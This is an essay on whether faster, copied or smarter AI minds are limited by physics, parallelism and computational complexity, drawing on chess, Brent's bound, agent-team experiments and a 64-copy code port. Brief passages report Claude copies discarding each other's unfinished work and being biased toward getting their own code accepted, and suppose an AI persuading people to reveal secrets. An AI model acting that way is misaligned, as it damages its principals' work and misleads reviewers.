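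Speed can help little if a task is simple enough. In noughts and crosses, a competent player already has a perfect strategy, and a faster player can only carry it out sooner. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to follow every possible line to the end of the game, but no real player has time for that. Extra speed therefore produces better moves in chess, and an opponent who sees only the moves could not tell whether the player is faster or cleverer.

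Extra speed adds little foresight to a full search, however. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the work by about 35. A thousandfold increase in speed lets a program look about two moves further ahead (counting each side's moves separately), or at best about four with the standard method for skipping lines that cannot affect the result. Deutsch attributes every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design in 1948 to ways of limiting the search to promising lines. He leaves out the contribution of faster hardware, but he is right that a program that searched every line would gain little from it.

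Hutter generalises from such cases that many AI algorithms give better answers the longer they run. On simple, well-defined planning problems, some would become perfect with unlimited time, while on messier learning problems they usually stop improving at a level short of the best. The extreme case is AIXI, a theoretical agent he defined, which would make the best possible decision in any situation if it had infinite computing power. No real computer can run AIXI, so it does not show how much intelligence a given amount of speed could produce, but it does mean that speed and intelligence are not wholly separate. Hutter also asks whether the faster of two programs that always give the same answers is more intelligent, and gives no firm answer. He concludes that "it is non-trivial to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence."

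Hutter remarks that humans are more intelligent than dogs and not just faster, even if nobody can say exactly why. How much a mind gains from extra time depends on how it uses that time. A good chess player plays much better with an hour per move than with a minute, while someone who has never learned the rules hardly benefits.

### How fast an artificial mind could run

Bostrom's minds that run ten thousand or a million times faster than a human are thought experiments, but the physical limits on computing leave room for great increases in speed. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), Sandberg explains that a component made of ordinary matter that switched more than about 10¹⁵ times a second would need so much energy that it would start to break its own chemical bonds. He put existing computers about five orders of magnitude below the hard limits on switching.

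The speed of light limits how large a fast mind can be. A signal travels at most about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so if signals from each part of a mind must reach every other part within a nanosecond, the mind can be at most about 30 centimetres across. A mind spread over a building 300 metres long could contain far more hardware, but a message would take at least a microsecond to cross it, which is a thousand times longer.

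Language models first reach a different limit, the speed at which memory can deliver their parameters. They write one fragment of a word at a time, and each fragment depends on the ones before it. In the simplest design, the hardware has to read all the model's parameters from memory to produce each fragment. If the parameters take up 100 billion bytes and the memory can deliver 5 trillion bytes a second, the model can produce at most 50 fragments a second, or around 38 words, however fast the processor does the arithmetic. That is about 15 times as fast as a person speaks. Spreading the parameters over eight such memories raises the limit to 400 fragments a second, though the chips then lose time exchanging results. The hardware can also serve many conversations at once with a single pass through the parameters, so it is usually easier to run a hundred copies of a model than to run one copy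 a hundred times faster.

These figures are close to an estimate by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who assumes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a powerful AI could absorb information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed, with millions of copies running. He used the same definition of powerful AI again in *The Adolescence of Technology*, but the estimate was a projection, not a measurement. Words per second are also a crude measure of thinking speed. A model may write ten thousand words of working on a problem that a specialist solves at a glance, or finish in a minute a program that would take her a day. The time needed to complete a whole task is a more useful measure in practice, including any time the model spends waiting for other software, people or a physical process.

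### Waiting for the world

Suppose a project needs a year of thought and a year of experiments. If thought becomes a thousand times faster, the thinking takes less than nine hours, and the project takes about a year instead of two. Going from a thousand times to a million times faster saves almost nine more hours. As Amdahl's law implies, the year of experiments now limits how much faster the project can get.

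Sending messages also takes time. A signal travelling through optical fibre at 70% of the speed of light needs at least 0.16 seconds to get from London to Sydney and back. For a mind that runs ten thousand times faster than a human, that is about 27 minutes of its own time, and for one that runs a million times faster, it is almost two days. Speaking to people is much slower. If a colleague takes ten seconds to answer a question, the first mind waits 28 hours of its own time and the second nearly four months.

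Sandberg explains why better instruments only partly solve the problem. A camera that takes pictures more often collects less light for each one, and photons arrive at irregular intervals. If 10,000 photons reach the camera in a hundredth of a second, the number varies randomly by about 1%. With an exposure ten thousand times shorter, the camera collects one photon on average, and often none. He writes that the world is dim and noisy to very fast eyes. It is also sluggish, since a robot arm or a lorry takes time to respond to a command, and larger machines tend to be slower. He expects fast computation to help small systems in bright, active surroundings more than large systems that depend on weak signals.

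A fast mind can still do things that a slow one cannot when an answer is useful only before a deadline. Sandberg's example is the Japanese earthquake warning system, which stops trains before the shock arrives. Similarly, an airbag controller has 15 to 30 milliseconds after a crash begins to decide whether to fire, which is too short for any human, however intelligent. Engineers had built electronics fast enough to do this by the early 1970s, and further increases in speed brought only modest improvements, mostly by making the decision more sophisticated. Sandberg also warns that a decision can come too early, when there is little data to base it on.

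Farming and industry have fewer deadlines of that kind. One participant in the reading group points out that a farmer who works ten times faster still gets only one summer a year. Another imagines an economy where everyone is ten times faster by supposing instead that physics is ten times slower. Plants grow at a tenth of their former speed, a day lasts 240 hours, and smelting and shipping become much slower. Services slow down much less, and e-mail hardly at all. This commenter expects growth to rise for a while as industry reorganises around its faster workers, then to slow once it has made the easy adjustments.

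### Thinking instead of experimenting

During the year of experiments, a researcher thinking at a thousand times human speed would have a thousand years of her own time to analyse the results and plan better experiments. How much would that help?

Suppose that one of a million possible explanations is correct, and that each experiment takes a month and gives a yes or a no. Testing the explanations one by one could take tens of thousands of years. Careful thought can reduce the work to 20 experiments if the researcher can design each one to rule out half of the remaining explanations, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. If she can also plan all 20 in advance and run them side by side, she finishes in a month. But no mind, however fast or smart, can guarantee an answer with 19 experiments, because 19 yes-or-no results can distinguish only 524,288 cases. In real science, often no available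 experiment comes close to splitting the possibilities in half.

Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, intrinsic complexity, constraints from humans, and physical laws. He cites particle physics, which has plenty of ingenious theories but too little data from accelerators to choose between them. He doubts that a superintelligence would do drastically better with the same data, though it could get a bigger accelerator built sooner. A shortage of data can also hold back AI training itself, for instance if systems need millions of recorded examples of people doing every job. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that such shortages would slow very rapid AI progress but not stop it.

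Amodei uses "intrinsic complexity" mainly to mean chaotic systems, such as three bodies orbiting one another, where tiny errors grow quickly. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by about ten days. Thinking a thousand times faster doesn't extend it at all if the forecaster already has a perfect model and enough time to run it.

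Human institutions are a less rigid limit. Clinical trials have legal requirements, people are slow to change their habits, and governments have procedures. Amodei thinks that some of these rules add needless delay, and that AI could help improve the trial system or develop science that reduces the need for human trials. He also writes that an AI with good values would not want to break laws or harm people to get results sooner. An AI without such values might ignore the rules, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow.

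Over longer periods, Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these obstacles. For example, a researcher may learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals. His main evidence comes from biology, where he thinks that about one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of all progress. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He takes such delays as a sign that good ideas were scarcer than laboratory time, and suggests that many more talented researchers could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold.

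This is encouraging for fast minds, but it doesn't quite show that speed was what biology lacked. Biologists spent part of those 25 years doing experiments to find out what the bacterial system does. Amodei also observes that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which he attributes to skill. A copy of one of those people running a thousand times faster might well have seen the use of CRISPR years earlier, but an equally fast copy of an average biologist might have spent the extra time on the projects average biologists were already pursuing. He adds that most such discoveries probably don't depend on one another, so researchers could work on many at once. A laboratory could do that with more minds as well as faster ones.

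## Copied minds: the limits of working in parallel

A thousand copies of a good biologist can pursue a thousand discoveries at once if no discovery depends on another, but if each discovery depends on the one before it, only one copy can work at a time. Most projects lie between these extremes, and complexity theory offers a way to measure how much of the work can be done in parallel.

### Total work and the longest chain

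Suppose a million people each hold a number and want to know the total. One person adding them all up needs 999,999 additions. If the people repeatedly pair off and add their two numbers, half a million numbers remain after one round, a quarter of a million after two, and a single total after 20. The *total work* is 999,999 additions either way. Pairing off shortens the *longest chain*, the longest sequence of steps in which each needs the result of the one before, to 20 additions.

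In 1974 the mathematician Richard Brent showed how these two quantities determine what extra processors can achieve. If a computation has total work W and a longest chain of D steps, p processors can finish it in at most

W/p + D

steps. To see why, sort the steps into D rounds so that every step depends only on earlier rounds. With w steps in a round, p processors need at most w/p + 1 steps to get through it, where the extra 1 allows for a last batch that doesn't keep everyone busy. Adding up the rounds gives W/p + D. No schedule can beat either W/p or D, so Brent's bound is never more than twice the best possible time.

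For the million numbers, a thousand workers need at most about 1,020 steps, while a million or a billion workers need 20. If each worker is s times faster, the bound becomes (W/p + D)/s, so more speed shrinks both terms while more copies shrink only W/p. D/W plays much the same role as the serial fraction in Amdahl's law.

A different method for the same problem may have a shorter chain, though. Someone who adds a million numbers by keeping a running total has a chain of 999,999 additions, and copies can't help her until somebody thinks of adding the numbers in pairs. Adding copies or speeding them up doesn't reduce D, just as it doesn't reduce f, the number of steps in the best method, but a smarter mind might reduce either by finding a better method.

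### Easy problems that may not divide

Some problems can be solved with very short chains of steps. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NC (short for "Nick's class", after Nicholas Pippenger) if a polynomial number of processors can solve it, for an input of size n, in fewer steps than some fixed power of log n. For an input of size one million, log n is about 20 and its cube is about 8,000. Methods this parallel exist for sorting, multiplying matrices, finding the shortest road between two towns, and the road builder's problem of connecting all the cities by the cheapest network.

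Every problem in NC is also in P, because one processor could do all the work in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that some problems in P are inherently sequential and so not in NC, but no one has proved it, just as no one has proved P ≠ NP. The best candidates are the *P-complete* problems. Each of them is in P, and fast parallel procedures can translate every other problem in P into it. If any P-complete problem were in NC, every problem in P would be too.

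A standard example is working out whether a logic circuit's final signal is true for given inputs. The circuit is a network of gates, each of which turns one or two true-or-false signals into another. A single processor can go through the gates in order, but a gate may depend on a long chain of earlier gates, and nobody knows a general way to skip ahead.

A small change to a problem can make it much easier to solve in parallel. Suppose a host goes down a list of names, inviting each person unless she has quarrelled with somebody already invited. Deciding whether the last person on the list gets an invitation is P-complete. But if the host will accept any group of guests who haven't quarrelled with each other, as long as everyone left out has quarrelled with someone invited, the problem has a fast parallel method, which Richard Karp and Avi Wigderson found in the 1980s. A collective that needs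 a good result, but not the exact result of one particular procedure, may be able to avoid the long chain of steps.

Copies can also greatly speed up work on P-complete problems, even though these are called "inherently sequential". Take a circuit with a million layers of a million gates each, where every gate depends only on the layer before. One processor needs a trillion steps to evaluate it, while a million processors need only a million, a millionfold speed-up. P-completeness only makes it unlikely that any method can reduce the time to a power of log n for every circuit, where n is the circuit's size.

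All these problems are easy in the usual sense. But the search through every assignment for a logical formula can be divided almost perfectly among copies, even though satisfiability is NP-complete. How hard a problem is for one mind is therefore a poor guide to how much a million copies would help. Complexity theory constrains collectives as well as smarter minds. If P ≠ NC, then on some problems a collective's speedup is much smaller than the number of minds in it, while a faster mind still gains the full factor of s.

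### One fast mind and many slow ones

A mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human can imitate a thousand humans by doing one step of each person's work in turn. After a thousand steps, each imitated person has advanced by one, so the group progresses about as fast as a real one would. The mind needs enough memory to keep track of a thousand lines of thought, and it loses some time switching between them.

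A thousand slow minds can't imitate the fast one in the same way. If the fast mind's work is one long chain of reasoning, only one slow mind can work on it at a time, so the group is no faster than a single member. This supports the view in *Superintelligence 5* that a fast mind can match a comparable collective. According to the same notes, variety may not give a group an advantage either, since one fast system could use different approaches at different times.

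A single fast mind can take turns doing the work of each member of a collective, but it can only be in one place at a time. The collective therefore keeps an advantage when a job needs a thousand pairs of hands or quick reactions in distant cities. The comparison also assumes that a thousandfold speed-up is as easy to get as a thousand copies, but for language models the speed-up is usually harder.

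### The cost of talking

Brent's bound treats messages as free. In a group of p workers there are p(p − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten workers and almost half a million for a thousand. Suppose a project contains 1,000 hours of perfectly divisible work, but each worker has to spend six minutes talking to every other. Each worker is then busy for

1,000/p + 0.1 × (p − 1)

hours. A hundred workers finish in about 20 hours, which is the best this group can do. A thousand need 101 hours, since each does one hour of work and spends the other hundred talking.

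Organisations avoid this by having each worker report to one coordinator, and coordinators report to others above them, so the number of levels grows only like log p. But each coordinator has to summarise, and a summary may leave out a fact that somebody else needed. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) gives some evidence on how soon coordination overhead appears among AI agents, meaning language models that take actions with software tools. When teams of agents built web applications, the number of tokens (word fragments) each agent processed was lowest with about eight agents and rose as the team grew beyond that. Token counts reflect a team's cost rather than its speed, so a larger team might still be worth paying for.

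Science as a whole may suffer from a similar problem. A commenter in the discussion below *Superintelligence 5* used four lists of significant advances to estimate that advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. The number of scientists grew by about the same factor, so the extra scientists hardly increased the rate of major discoveries. He blames limited attention, because a scientist can read only so many papers, however many are written. Another participant, who had worked on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), thinks that earlier scientists did the easy experiments. The first prize-winning measurements needed a flake and a few wires, while a publishable paper some years later needed several flawless layers stacked in exactly the right position. He also doubts that science would continue at its present rate if we cut it back to its size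 in 1700.

The estimate is unpublished and depends on what counts as significant, so it is weak evidence. If attention is the problem, AI copies that share memories might largely avoid it, but if the remaining discoveries are harder, shared memories would help much less.

### Planning with separate information

A mathematical result about teams seems to show that coordination is hard even for perfectly rational planners. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman 2013, first published in 2000) studies agents that act over a fixed number of steps in a world governed partly by chance. The agents share a reward, and the planner must decide in advance what each of them should do after every sequence of observations it might make. The problem is to determine whether some plan achieves at least a given average reward.

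If one agent always sees the full state of the world, the problem is P-complete. If the agent sees only part of the state, the problem is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. With two or more agents that each see something different, the problem is complete for NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have evidence that can take exponential time to check.

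This last result doesn't depend on a conjecture, because mathematicians have proved that NEXP contains problems outside P. So no polynomial-time method can find the best plan for such a team in every case, and the best methods most likely take doubly exponential time, roughly 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. Planning for two agents with separate information is provably harder than planning for one that sees everything. Most researchers expect it to also be harder than planning for one agent that sees only part of the state, but nobody has proved this.

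The proof uses a game about tiling a floor. The players get a set of tile types and rules about which types may lie next to each other. The floor may be a million squares wide and a million long. A million takes only 20 binary digits to write down, but the floor has a trillion squares. Each player learns the position of one of two randomly chosen squares and names a tile for it without talking to the other. They lose a point if they name different tiles for the same square, put a forbidden pair on neighbouring squares, or give the wrong tile for the starting corner. They can be sure of never losing a point only if they have agreed beforehand on a valid tiling of the entire floor, and finding out whether one exists is NEXP-complete.

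Ordinary teamwork rarely looks like this game. Two people carrying a sofa talk as they go and accept the occasional scratched wall, rather than working out the best response to every possible stumble. The theorem concerns the exact best plan in the worst case, and it assumes that communication is difficult or impossible. If the players could freely share everything they saw, they would in effect be one agent. Copies in the same data centre come close to that, but robots on a distant planet may not.

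The theorem implies that adding a second agent makes the *best* use of a team harder to find, not that it makes the team worse, since the second agent could always do nothing. A single fast mind would face the same problem if it had to program two robots and then lose contact with them. Being copies of one program helps a little, because two copies that run the same search for a tiling will arrive at the same one without communicating. They still have to find that tiling, though, and neither can see the other's square.

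### One agent against a team

Experiments with AI agents show how these limits affect more ordinary tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the others, they reported to a coordinator, debated with one another, or did both. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations. The table gives the single agent's average success rate on five of the sets, and the relative change in that rate with the worst and best kinds of team.

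| Task | Single agent | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | +6% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −15% | −2% |
| Making items in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −39% |

On the remaining set, which was command-line tasks, separate agents gained 2% and a team with a coordinator lost 19%. The average over all tasks and teams was a loss of 0.3%, but the results vary so much that this average is not very informative.

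The financial tasks divide naturally among agents. One can study news and regulation, another a company's official filings, and a third its operations, and a coordinator then combines their findings. Making a wall in the game Minecraft, by contrast, takes three steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, lay out the stone, and craft the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the third could have done all three steps and the others only produced messages.

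This fits the idea of a longest chain well, but the experiment doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of sequence. Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, and the single agent was above that level on the Minecraft tasks and below it on the financial ones. The single agent's high success rate can't be the whole explanation, since it did even better on office tasks, where teams lost little.

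More importantly, each team had the same total number of reasoning rounds as the single agent. The experiment therefore measures the effect of dividing a fixed amount of thought among up to four copies. It doesn't measure how soon the copies finish, or what they could do if each had as much time as the single agent. The builders of a collective superintelligence would mostly care about those questions, because it could do far more thinking in total.

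### Sixty-four copies and one engineer

Jarred Sumner's port of Bun is a much larger case of copies at work. Bun runs software written in JavaScript, and Sumner, its creator, has worked for Anthropic since the company bought Bun in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used an unreleased Claude model to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the job took 11 days and cost around $165,000 at normal prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year.

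The work suited copies unusually well. Different copies could translate Bun's 1,448 Zig files separately, and they could use a test program with more than a million checks to see whether the result behaved like the original. Even so, they got in one another's way at first. Several copies shared the same working folder, and within minutes one ran a command that set aside everybody's unfinished changes, and another ran a command that threw changes away. Sumner banned such commands and divided the copies among four folders. Later, a single slow text search froze the shared disk for minutes.

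Sumner's record of the changes also shows which stages had to be done in order. On 4 May, the first full day, the copies added almost 800,000 lines, but none of the new program worked yet. The remaining ten days went mostly on making it compile, then start, then pass its tests, and each stage depended on the one before. The compile stage began with about 16,000 errors, which the copies could again share out. Sumner spent three hours at the start working out translation rules with Claude, tried them on three files before using them on the rest, and then watched the process for most of the 11 days.

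By Sumner's figures, the project finished about 33 times sooner than it would have with three engineers. Most or all of that speedup came from the number of copies. If 64 copies had run without a break, they would have worked almost 17,000 hours, compared with about 5,400 for three engineers in a normal year. Each copy would then have achieved less per hour than an engineer, partly because for every copy that wrote code, two reviewed it and another applied the corrections. But the three-engineer figure is Sumner's estimate, and nobody ran the comparison.

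The new version caused 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), all of which the team has since fixed. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the story, but Willison (2026) checked part of it by looking inside his own installation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where he found the version number of the then unreleased Rust edition of Bun. The case shows that dozens of copies can now do a large job that is easy to divide and test, but not how they would manage a project without an existing program and tests to work from.

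### Copies that make the same mistakes

Taking a group's most common answer improves reliability only to the extent that its members' mistakes are independent. If each of 11 people is right 90% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right about 99.97% of the time. If they are copies that always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 90% of the time, even with a million copies.

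Real copies fall between these extremes. Suppose each copy estimates how long a project will take, and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ. Averaging the estimates of p copies is then as good as averaging

1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/p)

independent estimates of the same quality. This is Amdahl's formula with the correlation in place of the serial fraction. At ρ = 0.2, ten copies are worth about 3.6 independent estimators, and a million are worth just under five.

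Copies don't have to do everything the same way. When they run the random method for 3-SAT, for example, each makes its own random choices. Giving them different instructions, tools and information also makes their work less alike. But running more copies doesn't remove the weaknesses they all share from training, such as a false belief or a failure to recognise a certain kind of bug.

The evidence on the size of this common part is still thin. Kim and colleagues report that agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for a team with a coordinator. These figures are estimates of extra work, based on records of the agents' activity, so they aren't strong evidence that unchecked copies repeat mistakes. The share of tasks that teams got wrong was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. The separate agents also never voted, so the experiment doesn't test whether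 a majority of copies is more reliable than one.

Sumner had copies review one another's code and found it useful. The reviewers saw only the proposed change, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. One reviewer caught code that looked plausible and compiled but would have released the same memory twice. Evidently a copy can find a mistake that another copy has made. The reviews did not catch everything, since 19 regressions appeared later, and nobody knows how many other mistakes all the copies missed.

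Copying also has advantages. A developer that trains one good model can run as many copies as its hardware allows, whereas a firm that trains one good engineer has only one. *Superintelligence 5* notes that Bostrom also expects duplicated minds to have well-aligned goals, and some kinds to share memories, which could spare a collective much of the bargaining and supervision that human organisations need. But shared aims are less certain than shared skills, because copies act on their instructions as well as their training. Sumner separated writers from reviewers because he found that a copy that had written some code was biased towards getting it accepted.

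### Where people set the pace

Most AI-written software still goes through people before it is used. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers to study how much of the gain from AI remains after this step. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, then compared their later activity. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, was associated with 180% more commits (recorded sets of changes to a program), but only 50% more projects and 30% more releases.

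They attribute the difference to the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution in their model, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is 0.25. At that value, AI output is a poor substitute for human effort. If the two start out equally important at some stage of production, doubling the AI output raises the final output by about 21%, and increasing it without limit raises it by only 26%.

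The study measures a human bottleneck but can't fully separate it from other explanations. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and some of the extra code may not have been worth releasing. The three economists also looked at four large app marketplaces and found more new apps, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after release. Perhaps the apps were poor, or users take time to discover them.

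*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technical chief asked them to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that normally need someone's approval. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The paper attributes a 1.46-fold increase to AI, based on comparing each developer before and after adopting it and allowing for changes that affected everyone. Some stricter estimates are smaller and uncertain, because the tools were not assigned at random.

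The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. AI-written changes may also take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than human-written code.

The company dealt with the queue mainly by shifting review from people to AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Human review therefore limited output only while the company required it, whereas no change of policy can shorten a long chain of dependent steps.

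It is hard to tell whether the company lost anything by this. He et al. found that developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers reverse only the changes they know are faulty. If the AI that reviews the code tends to miss the same errors as the AI that wrote it, some defects will get past both and won't show up in the number of reversals until someone runs into the consequences.

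## Smarter minds: how tightly the bounds bind

A smarter mind is expected to find better methods, but a hardness result limits how good any method can be. Some writers conclude from this that no AI, however clever, could be much more capable than a person.

### The argument from hardness

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern reconstructs this argument from other people's remarks before attacking it. Its main steps are:

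1. Most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent are NP-hard or worse.
2. Anyone can solve such tasks only at small sizes.
3. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger ones brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term effects.

If all five are true, even the best AI would change little. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, reasoned similarly that some mathematical problems will always challenge computers, so the people who work on them need never fear for lack of work. He contrasted these problems with chess and Go, which machines had mastered. Gwern points out that chess and Go are computationally hard too. (Strictly, this is true of versions played on boards of any size, since a hardness result needs something that can grow.)

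Walsh makes a more careful case, using complexity only to argue against runaway growth in machine intelligence. In 2016 he still expected machines to surpass humans within 30 or 40 years. He also anticipated the reply that AI mostly relies on heuristics, which are rules of thumb that often work well on problems nobody can solve in the worst case. He wrote that heuristics have limits too, so there will be classes of problems that a superhuman intelligence cannot solve well, "even approximately".

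Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that a machine doesn't need to solve unsolvable problems to count as superintelligent, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. He also thinks that quantum computers, or some machine not yet invented, would avoid most of the limits. This is much less convincing, because when the only method is to try possibilities, the best quantum algorithm reduces 2ⁿ steps to about 2^(n/2), which only doubles the size of problem that can be solved.

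The same paper quotes an earlier concession of his that goes further than Walsh. If P ≠ NP, he wrote, some problems will always have only approximate solutions, and "any improvements in solutions will come from additional hardware resources not higher intelligence." This doesn't follow, because P ≠ NP rules out an efficient method that is always exactly right but still allows better slow methods, such as the 1998 method for 3-SAT, and better approximations. For example, if the direct road between two cities on the van driver's map is never longer than a detour, a simple method guarantees a tour at most twice as long as the shortest. In 1976, without new hardware, Nicos Christofides found an efficient method that guarantees a tour at most one and a half times as long as the shortest.

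### When hard problems turn out to be easy

A task that is NP-hard in general can still be easy in the cases people usually meet. Sorting is not NP-hard, but it shows how much the worst case can differ from the usual one. Quicksort picks one item, splits the rest into smaller and larger ones, and repeats this on each part. If the splits are very uneven, sorting a million items takes about a trillion steps, whereas another method, merge sort, never needs more than about 20 million. Programmers often still prefer quicksort because very uneven splits are rare and it is usually faster.

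The difference is larger still for satisfiability. In a trillion steps, the 1998 method is guaranteed to solve the hardest 3-SAT formulas only up to about 103 variables. Gwern cites a 2012 paper by Jussi Rintanen whose program solved a planning problem about satellites by turning it into a formula with almost 20 million variables and 70 million conditions. Once translated, the formula took 14.5 seconds to solve, and the program never had to undo a choice. Even random 3-SAT formulas are mostly easy unless they have close to 4.3 conditions per variable, because formulas with far fewer conditions have many solutions and those with far more soon lead to a contradiction.

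Real instances of hard problems often have a structure that makes them easier. Ramez Naam, a technologist who doubts that AIs could rapidly design ever better minds, cites protein folding as a task that can be exponentially hard. In standard simplified models, finding the lowest-energy shape of an arbitrary chain is NP-hard. But evolution has favoured chains that fold easily, because a protein that needed an exponential search to find its shape would be useless to a cell. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as experiments could measure them.

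Structure in the data can even let a method avoid a proven lower bound. Any method that sorts n items by comparing them two at a time needs about n·log n comparisons in the worst case. But an examiner with a million scripts marked from 0 to 100 can sort them into 101 piles, one for each mark, in a million steps. The bound doesn't apply because the examiner never compares one script with another.

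Randomness helps if a tiny chance of error is acceptable. Long before the 2002 proof that testing for primes is in P, programmers used a randomized test that catches a non-prime at least three times out of four. After 20 rounds, a non-prime has less than one chance in a trillion of passing. But most researchers doubt that randomness could make NP-hard problems easy.

Approximation matters most for the van driver. A route-planning program can start with a rough tour and keep making small changes that shorten it. On a flat map with straight roads, for instance, uncrossing a tour that crosses itself always makes it shorter. A separate calculation gives a length that no tour can beat, so the programmer knows how much shorter the tour could possibly get. By 2007, according to Gwern, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible.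 They had also found the exact shortest tour for a problem with 85,900 stops. These results are old, but they are already far better than the worst case would suggest.

An agent can also change a problem to make it easier. A warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way can follow lines on the floor, and a delivery company can ask its customers to collect their parcels from a few shops. Gwern quotes a remark attributed to John von Neumann, a founder of computer science, that we shall predict all stable processes and control all unstable ones. An AI that can't predict what a crowd will do may still be able to control where it goes by locking a door.

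So the first two steps of the argument fail for many tasks. A proof that the general problem is hard gives little idea of how well a good heuristic will plan next week's deliveries.

### Problems that stay hard

Walsh is nevertheless right that some problems are hard even to approximate. In a 3-SAT formula where every condition mentions three different variables, a condition such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is true" fails in only one of the eight possible cases, so flipping a coin for every variable satisfies seven eighths of the conditions on average. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed share above seven eighths is NP-hard, even when all the conditions can be satisfied at once. If P ≠ NP, even a superintelligence could not efficiently guarantee a higher fixed share than coin flips achieve on average.

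For other problems, people may have found the best possible guarantee by hard work. Suppose a host wants to divide her guests between two tables and separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. A method that Michel Goemans and David Williamson published in the 1990s separates, on average, at least 87.8% of the maximum possible number of pairs. If OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture holds, guaranteeing more is NP-hard.

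The limit for the driver's map depends on the roads. If the only rule is that a direct road is never longer than a detour, guaranteeing a tour within 0.8% of the shortest is NP-hard. If the roads are straight lines on a flat map, efficient methods can guarantee a tour within any fixed percentage of the shortest, including 0.8%, but their running time rises steeply as the percentage shrinks.

These theorems limit guarantees, which have to hold for every instance. They don't prevent a heuristic from getting within a twentieth of a per cent of the optimum on a particular world map, and someone who can see how well it did may not care about the guarantee. But worst cases matter much more when an opponent chooses the instance. An attacker who knows how a quicksort program picks its pivots can send lists that make it take a trillion steps.

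Cryptographers try to put every attacker in that position. Some newer ciphers rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The closest vector problem is to find the lattice point nearest to a given location. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, welcomes one of OpenAI's August results, which proves, without relying on anything like the Unique Games Conjecture, that this problem is hard to approximate.

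That theorem doesn't prove the ciphers secure, because breaking them requires only a much rougher approximation, and finding one is probably not NP-hard. A different kind of evidence comes from Miklós Ajtai, who showed in 1996 that anyone who could solve random instances of a certain lattice problem could also solve every instance of a related approximation problem. So if the worst instances of the second problem are hard, typical instances of the first are hard too. Such a strong link between worst and average cases is unusual, but nobody has proved that the worst instances are hard.

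A secure cipher might not keep a secret from a clever attacker. Gwern lists methods that the US National Security Agency used, according to Edward Snowden's leaks: intercepting computers in the post, stealing private keys, tapping fibre-optic cables and planting weaknesses in software. He concludes that the exact difficulty of factoring is often among the least important influences on a system's security. An AI that couldn't solve a single large factoring problem might still read an encrypted message by persuading somebody to reveal it.

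### What a slightly better answer is worth

When a problem really takes exponential time, the best agent can solve only slightly larger instances. For the argument to hold, slightly better performance must also be worth only slightly more, and chess is a good test of this.

Suppose that the first player to make a serious mistake loses the game, and that the game is a draw if neither makes one in 40 moves. One player makes a serious mistake on 1% of her moves and her opponent on 2% of his. Someone who watched a few of their moves would see no difference. But she wins about 47% of the games and loses about 23%, so she would win a hundred-game match more than 99% of the time.

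Real ratings give a similar picture. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the standard formula for her average score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

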